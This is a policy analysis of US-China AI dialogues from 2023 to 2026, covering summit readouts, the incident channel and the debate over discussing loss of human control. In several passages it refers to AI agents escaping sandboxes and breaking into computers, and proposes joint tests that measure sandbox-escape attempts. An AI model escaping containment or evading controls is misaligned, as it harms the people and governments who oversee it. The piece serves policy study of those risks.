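Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. The Chinese account also listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. Press reports before the meeting had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither government's account included one or named a specific danger for the talks to address.

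The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then at the National Security Council and later at Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The agencies that usually handle China's AI policy, including the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, played a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

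Geopolitechs infers from these choices that the two governments wanted different things. Beijing seems to have valued the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had earlier. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls on chips. China wanted the UN to lead the writing of global rules, while the Americans avoided words such as "rules" and spoke of building consensus.

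Both sides called the meeting constructive but announced no joint projects. That August they agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but it never took place under Biden.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' readouts. This is the most specific promise about AI that the two governments have both put in writing. Both readouts also recorded that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear promise, and six months before the meeting an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

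The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, but Geopolitechs reads it as a promise that AI will not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. The sentence does not specify what human control requires.

Regular talks might have settled that, but in July 2024 China had ended its talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). Four months later, Xi accepted the general principle but did not reopen the talks, where experts could have worked out how to apply it.

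After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the US and Chinese governments argued mainly about chips. China's account of Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea that October listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, but no official dialogue followed that year.

### The Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman did not name any topics.

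The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, but American officials had described it on television. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some, but that competition between the two countries made it hard to agree on them.

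Two other claims from that summit help in judging what American officials later said about AI. Trump said he had given Xi a proposal for "denuclearization" and received a very positive response, though he added that nobody had committed to anything. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. Davenport found neither claim in the Chinese statements. In September, the Chinese list of results from the Washington summit included a milder sentence on Iran but nothing on American or Chinese nuclear arms. An American claim that Beijing has not confirmed may therefore describe either a real understanding or only a hope.

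### The alert proposal in New York

On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that the two countries tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He told reporters it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency", and presented the idea as a communication channel rather than a treaty, according to Stanciuc.

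The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. They reportedly wanted companies in both countries to share information about threats. Li described the talks as "not bad". The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned only "AI-related issues" and did not address the alert proposal.

Finance and trade officials led these talks, whereas security officials and diplomats had led the ones in Geneva. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He meet often and can take proposals directly to their presidents, which may be why an incident channel followed within a week. But a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the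 AI talks, and the current tariff truce expires in January 2027. The lead negotiators are also not AI specialists.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* the next day. Each has a short passage on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

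| Point | American wording | Chinese wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Only the American text uses Trump's term for AI |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it | The American wording suggests that it already existed |
| Subject | Views on risks and benefits | The same | None |
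| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Only the American wording would allow an earlier meeting |
| Incident channel | The countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" | None apart from the term |

The two texts are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments seem to have counted the New York talks as the first.

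Each side also said things that the other did not confirm. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). His own ministry's list does not include that promise. Wang also said the two countries should each use their strengths rather than guard against each other, which was probably a polite complaint about export controls.

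Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" over AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump and Xi did not seem to agree about the danger. Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

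At the summit, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to the Chinese list. The memorandum would not be specific to AI, but it could matter in an AI crisis. The Chinese text gave few details, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The report also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship depend less on the two presidents.

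### Bessent's agenda

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of what the dialogue should cover. The Treasury released the text, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control of the technology. He also expected them to set up a direct line so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models.

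Neither of the September texts had mentioned testing, so it was new as a written topic, but only as an American expectation. The Chinese state news agency's article on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), includes Bessent's words about shared risks and misunderstandings but does not mention his plans for testing.

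### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report presents this as Xi's view but uses the words "the two sides agreed" for a plan to improve relations in general, so the different wording on AI was probably deliberate.

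Trump described an agreement with Xi on AI guardrails but did not say what the guardrails would be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", while a later column by Catherine Thorbecke calls them "joint guardrails". Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence (by which he may have meant just AI) with great interest but without going into its definition. On the same day, he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he thought of the guardrails as a few promises between two countries.

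Bessent gave the only detail the next day, in two versions, in an interview with CNBC. In the first, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne quotes him. The first is much stricter. Some warships carry automatic guns that can shoot down an incoming missile before a sailor has time to approve each shot, which the first version would seem to forbid and the second would not.

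Neither government's written statements after the meeting include such an agreement, and the Chinese readout does not mention military AI. Xi plausibly accepted something like the second version, since he had already agreed in writing to human control of nuclear weapons. The first version is hard to reconcile with American policy, because the Pentagon's rules allow some autonomous weapons and the US government wants any international agreement on them to be non-binding. Until China confirms the military understanding, it is best treated as one government's account of a conversation.

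### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the exchange that both governments had promised for November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the dialogue and that he expected the Shenzhen summit to advance it, according to The Straits Times. The presidents did discuss AI at the summit, and either government could count that conversation as the exchange. But neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's remarks the day after the summit mention a separate meeting of officials. Both sides had also promised a second round of the Geneva talks, which did not happen, so the promise alone is not enough to assume that officials met.

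Little is known about the incident channel either. The September announcements do not name the offices that will staff it. Stan points out that the White House did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Bessent has hinted twice at when a government would use it. In September he proposed national security events as the threshold, and in November he spoke of serious incidents involving the alerting country's own models. On that basis, Washington would warn Beijing if an American company's agent escaped and broke into Chinese computers. It would not have to warn Beijing if American criminals attacked a Chinese bank with a Chinese open-weight model. China has not publicly accepted either condition.

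### The topics compared

The table sorts the main items by topic. "Both" means that the item appears in written statements from each government.

| Topic | What officials discussed or agreed | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI-directed cyberattacks and misuse of agents | September 2026 | Reported as an American plan |
| Cyber | Sharing of threat information by companies | September 2026 | Reported as an American plan |
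| Non-state misuse | Keeping advanced models away from non-state groups | May 2026 | Spoken, by Bessent |
| Non-state misuse | Preventing "misuse and abuse", with no culprit named | September 2026 | Spoken, by Wang |
| Military and nuclear | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Written, both |
| Military and nuclear | Prudent development of military AI | November 2024 | Written, both |
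| Military and nuclear | A memorandum on military crises, not specific to AI | September 2026 | Written, in the Chinese text |
| Military and nuclear | Human involvement in military decisions | November 2026 | Spoken, by Bessent |
| Model testing | Methods for testing models before release | November 2026 | Written, in an American speech |
| Loss of control | Human judgement in command of AI | November 2026 | Written, in the same speech |
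| Loss of control | AI always under human control | November 2026 | Written, in the Chinese readout, as Xi's view |
| Several or unspecified | A government dialogue on AI | November 2023 | Written, both |
| Several or unspecified | Misuse of AI, including by China | May 2024 | Written, in the American readout |
| Several or unspecified | A dialogue on risks and benefits | September 2026 | Written, both |
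| Several or unspecified | A channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Written, both |
| Several or unspecified | "Guardrails" | November 2026 | Spoken, by Trump |

Eight of the 16 items concern near-term security issues, and only two concern loss of control. Those two are also the vaguest, since neither specifies which systems people might lose control of, how that could happen or what the governments would do about it. The two governments may also mean different things by "control".

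Near-term items are more numerous, but most are not firm commitments. Both governments have made a specific written promise only on military and nuclear matters. The written record does not mention cyberattacks, although both countries suffer them constantly, and the evidence that American officials wanted to discuss them comes from a press report. Officials may have said more about sensitive subjects in private, so a count of public items is only a rough guide to what they discussed.

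Some of the near-term items, especially the promise on nuclear weapons, also concern catastrophic harm. The incident channel could also help guard against loss of control if the governments define an incident broadly enough to include an AI agent that escapes without doing much damage. If they count only events that harm national security, a warning might come too late for either side to learn that its own systems have the same flaw.

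### Britain, the European Union and France

The United States and China have both signed a much clearer statement on loss of control, but at a British summit rather than in their own talks. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on frontier AI. It warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of possible catastrophic harm, but set no limits. Britain had invited China, which sent its vice-minister for science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. On the second day, a smaller group that included the United States and Britain, but not China, agreed to work with companies on testing models before release. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would therefore bring China into work it was left out of in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement while the United States and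 Britain refused.

The European Union has discussed AI with China within a wider dialogue on digital policy. The European Commission's vice-president, Věra Jourová, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led a round in Beijing in September 2023, which also covered online platforms, flows of industrial data and the safety of goods sold online. European officials explained the AI Act, which was still a draft. Such talks can help companies on each side understand the other's rules, but they did not address how to prevent an AI catastrophe. France went beyond talks in May 2024, when it issued a joint declaration on AI with China during Xi's visit to Paris. The United States and China have no equivalent, although France had less at stake because it was not competing with China for the lead in AI.

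### Unofficial dialogues

In "Track 2" talks, experts and former officials meet without committing their governments, so they can discuss ideas that serving officials would have to avoid. The longest-running series on AI, held by Tsinghua University's security centre and Brookings, began in October 2019. It had reached 14 rounds by August 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. The series started five years before the nuclear statement and kept experts in contact when their governments had no AI dialogue, including after the official talks lapsed in 2024. However, it is hard to show that a particular official promise came from it.

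In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had also met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. Officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about the meetings. Their awareness is better evidence of a link with official diplomacy, since governments can learn from such talks what the other side might accept.

Scientists have gone furthest on loss of control. In March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They called for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, or deceive their makers. They also wanted to prevent AI from carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. When the American and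 Chinese governments held their talks in Geneva two months later, neither side's public summary mentioned any of these red lines.

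## Whether government talks should take up loss of human control

American and Chinese leaders both say that people should stay in control of AI, but their officials have not publicly discussed how people might lose that control. Some analysts want the official dialogue to address this now, along with the pace of AI development. Others would wait until the talks have produced something practical.

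### The case for raising it now

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted loss of control to be the main subject of the September 2026 talks. It proposed that American officials first give a technical briefing on the Hugging Face breach and answer Chinese questions about it, then ask directly whether Beijing would consider ways to pace AI development. The Center suggested five results to work towards, though it did not expect a treaty.

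| Proposed result | What it would involve | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI "red phone" | A line for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in September as the incident channel |
| A definition of "genuine security threat" | A narrow list of dangers that would justify pacing, which the governments could extend later | None published |
| A working group on pacing | Regular meetings of officials, scientists, companies and safety groups | A general dialogue, with no announced group on pacing |
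| Open safety research | A joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest work on alignment and control | None announced |
| A statement by the presidents | Trump and Xi would express concern about loss of control and commit to talks on pacing | None; each government published its own account |

The governments have therefore agreed only to the first result, which is also the least demanding.

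The Center argues that a developer who keeps the best control methods secret makes it more likely that someone else will build a system nobody can control. It thinks Americans could gain from sharing these methods even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies might build them into their open-weight models. But some alignment methods also make AI more useful. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make models follow people's wishes, helped make ChatGPT successful. An army would also value AI that reliably follows orders. The two governments would have to decide which methods were safe to share, and a general declaration would not settle that.

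The technical briefing would follow Helen Toner's advice to show China honestly what the United States has observed and how it is responding. Toner calls the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. Chinese officials might trust the briefing more than a forecast because it would embarrass an American company and require nothing of China.

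The Institute for Progress (IFP) makes a more conditional proposal, under which the two governments would write guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and discuss which verification methods they would use if they ever needed them. Developers would move people and chips away from the riskiest research only if that research crossed an agreed threshold. American and Chinese developers set a small precedent when they both signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

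The Chinese government has already raised the subject. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call in July to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI chose its quotations to show that China is willing to talk, so technical documents written for use inside China are better evidence. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in a Chinese plan for AI standards.

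### The case for leaving it until later

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the dialogue should consist of regular meetings where technical experts from both governments compare how they test models and reduce risks, rather than negotiate. The experts would start with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Red lines and limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides trusted each other more.

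One proposed model is the 2024 statement in which the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country already wanted this for its own weapons, so neither had to give anything up. An agreement to slow AI development is different, because a country that slows down loses something if its rival does not.

The long-running dispute over technology hindered the 2024 Geneva talks between the US and China, rather than speculation about future AI. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Chinese side concentrated on criticising American restrictions, and some Americans complained privately that the meeting had not seriously dealt with frontier risks. The talks therefore don't support the fear that a topic as broad as loss of human control would stall practical work.

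Another fear is that talks would help the rival. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the dialogue could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese intelligence officers could hope to learn the same about the United States from an American briefing, and a full account of the July breach would describe flaws that attackers could use. American officials could reduce this risk by discussing only flaws that engineers had already repaired.

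Chinese officials may also suspect that pacing is meant to hold their country back. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the Chinese technology analyst Xiang Ligang, who calls it contradictory for Amodei to seek China's cooperation on pacing while trying to "widen America's lead". American officials who raised pacing would need to show that their own companies would slow down too.

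A rough calculation shows how much practical progress would be worth risking. Suppose the talks have a 60% chance of producing a working incident channel, and that raising loss of control would cut this to 50%. Suppose it would also create a 5% chance of a useful agreement on loss of control. Raising the subject would then be worthwhile if that agreement was worth at least

(0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.05 = 2 times as much as the channel

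Anyone who thinks loss of control could kill everyone would easily accept that. But the numbers are invented, and sceptics would say the 5% should be close to zero. Officials could learn more by asking their counterparts privately, which would put less of the practical work at risk than a public demand would.

### Four cases to test a definition

China's demand that the two countries separate genuine security threats from technological competition could be a starting point for talks. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese document on AI *anquan* may cover anything from a rogue system to political control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI in September. One was a threat to the country's political regime, which American officials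 would hardly accept as a shared concern. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that the two countries fear the same things.

Neither government has published a ruling on the four cases below, so the table infers their views from their policies.

| Case | Likely American view | Likely Chinese view |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes and breaks into foreign computers | A threat, if the incident is serious enough | A threat, and a reason to investigate the developer |
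| A company releases an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities | A threat, especially if the model is Chinese | Mainly competition, though misuse is a concern |
| A company distils a rival's model without permission | Theft, and a threat to national security | Competition |
| A company starts a training run ten times larger than any before | A threat if the company is Chinese, progress if it is American | Progress if the company is Chinese, a possible threat if it is American |

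The escaped agent is the easiest case, because the victim can see the intrusion and nobody has to prove a hostile motive. The governments would probably disagree about what to do next. Beijing has asked for outside audits of American companies, while Washington might want only a warning and technical details.

The United States and China would disagree more about the open-weight model. American officials worry that criminals could download it, but MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see any pressure on its open models as an attempt to make its industry less competitive. This disagreement may arise soon, because IFP estimates that Chinese organisations will be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, though it does not know whether the developer will let anyone download it.

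Copying a model through distillation becomes a safety problem if the copy has dangerous abilities but lacks the original's safeguards. Officials could then discuss the copy as they would any other dangerous model and leave the question of theft to trade negotiators.

The large training run matters most to supporters of pacing, and it is the hardest case to settle. Size does not prove that a model will be dangerous, and each government would be inclined to trust its own companies. Xie Hui (2026), a researcher at a Chinese foreign policy institute, asks in *“中国AI威胁论”*, a commentary on the idea of a Chinese AI threat, whether officials in Washington judge a technology by its use or by its owner. The question applies equally to Beijing. Officials could test any definition by swapping the two countries. If an American would object to a Chinese training run but not to an identical American one,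 the objection is about competition. Officials would probably object to the escaped agent whichever country it came from, but in both capitals they would object to the large training run only if it were the other country's.

### Who knows and who decides

Even with a shared definition, each government would need people who could apply it. Asia Society argues that this may be a more immediate obstacle than distrust, because the necessary knowledge and powers are spread across many agencies.

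| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI; the Energy Department and its laboratories, for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Judging security threats | The National Security Agency, the national cyber director and other security agencies | The ministries of state security and public security, and the armed forces |
| Regulating companies | The Commerce Department, mainly through export controls | The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the state planning commission |
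| Talking to foreign governments | The Treasury and the State Department | The foreign and commerce ministries |
| Reaching the president | Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and senior vice premiers |

CAISI has the most expertise on the American side, but companies submit their models to it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

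China's Cyberspace Administration has more formal power, because developers must register AI services with it and pass security assessments. But it does not specialise in evaluating the risks of frontier AI. The foreign ministry can speak for China abroad, but it relies on outside experts and cannot give orders to the security services or the industry ministry.

The gap in government expertise is wider for loss of control than for cyberattacks. Intelligence agencies have their own hackers, but AI companies employ most of the people who have watched an advanced agent escape. Talks on the subject would need to include those people, or at least give officials a way to consult them quickly.

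Accounts differ on what went wrong in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander describe American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats, while Asia Society thinks both sides sent generalists. Either way, at least one side lacked technical experts. Asia Society concludes that presidential support without the right agencies "produces a channel rather than a process". This is a good reason to expect slow progress on a shared definition, but not to avoid the subject. A few engineers could brief Chinese officials on the July breach without any new agency.

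### Chips, trade and Taiwan

Bessent leads both the AI dialogue and the trade negotiations, so negotiators could tie concessions in one to demands in the other. According to TechCentral (2026), he said in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. IFP and Anthropic both want tighter chip controls, partly to strengthen the American position in talks.

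MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the dialogue, and they reject any deal that would give China better chips for restricting its open models. This separation can work while experts only exchange information, since neither side gives up anything it would want compensation for. It would be much harder to maintain in talks on pacing, because a limit on large training runs restricts what a country may do with its chips, and China, which has fewer of them, would probably ask for something in return.

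Xiao advises both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards.

A dispute over Taiwan could interrupt the talks even if officials never mentioned the island. In DigiChina's collection on the May summit, Feifei Hung of the Asia Society describes how the Trump administration has used arms sales to Taiwan as leverage with Beijing. China ended nuclear talks over such sales in 2024 and might do the same with an AI dialogue. Aidan Powers-Riggs, another contributor, points out that buying Nvidia's H200 chips would make Chinese companies more dependent on supply chains that run through Taiwan.

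The dialogue has so far continued despite the American rule on rented chips. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. But Beijing may not yet have decided how to respond to the new rule. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations further.

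### Where the two agendas overlap

Much of the practical work on near-term security also concerns loss of control. To find out whether a model can hack, testers let it attack practice targets inside a sandbox. They need to be sure it cannot get out, so experts who compare such tests will also have to compare containment methods. A report on an incident in which an agent escaped can help other developers check whether their own controls have the same weakness.

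MacCarthy and Schonander's narrow agenda includes alignment and techniques for keeping models inside safe environments. They therefore disagree with the Center for American Progress less about which technical subjects to discuss than about what the talks should lead to. The Center wants officials to explore a slowdown, while MacCarthy and Schonander would not even aim for shared norms.

Other parts of the agenda on catastrophic risk do not fit into narrow talks. Tests of a finished model can show what it can do, but not how quickly its developer is using AI to build the next one. A government also cannot learn from incident reports when to stop a training run that has caused no harm. Officials could exchange test results for years without deciding whether to limit automated AI research.

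The more useful division is therefore between sharing information and restricting development. Containment failures belong in the talks now, because they have already happened and both countries can learn from them without giving up their competitive position. Limits on the pace of development need a separate discussion with people authorized to make commitments, and that discussion will almost certainly include chips.

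### Whether the talks have widened

Between May and November, the American list of topics grew from misuse by non-state groups to include incident alerts and model testing. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI progress would create a need for "new areas of risk management". China has not publicly matched this list, and the two governments' written commitments on AI have not changed since September.

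There is little evidence that the narrow talks have displaced harder questions. If they had, leaders might cite the incident channel as a reason not to do more. Trump's stated reason is instead American leadership, as it was before the channel existed. But the agreement is only ten weeks old, and officials could still use it as an excuse.

### Signs that would settle the dispute

A published definition of an AI incident would be the first useful sign, especially if it covered harmless escapes.

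The membership of a technical working group would also reveal a lot. CAISI's participation would suggest that the US government wanted a serious discussion of testing. Asia Society is watching whether China sends Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. A second meeting soon after a quarrel over chips or Taiwan would be better evidence than a first meeting during a truce.

A joint test would be more convincing still. Experts from both countries could give the same open-weight model the same tasks and measure how often it tried to leave its sandbox. Neither side would have to give the other access to a secret model. If their results differed, they would have to find out whether the cause was the sandbox, the instructions or the way they counted attempts, and they would learn about each other's methods in the process.

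Trump and Xi will have an early chance to announce any of these steps when they meet in Miami in mid-December. If 2027 brings more promises of human control but no definition, technical meetings or tests, critics will have good reason to say that the talks have become a substitute for dealing with the danger.
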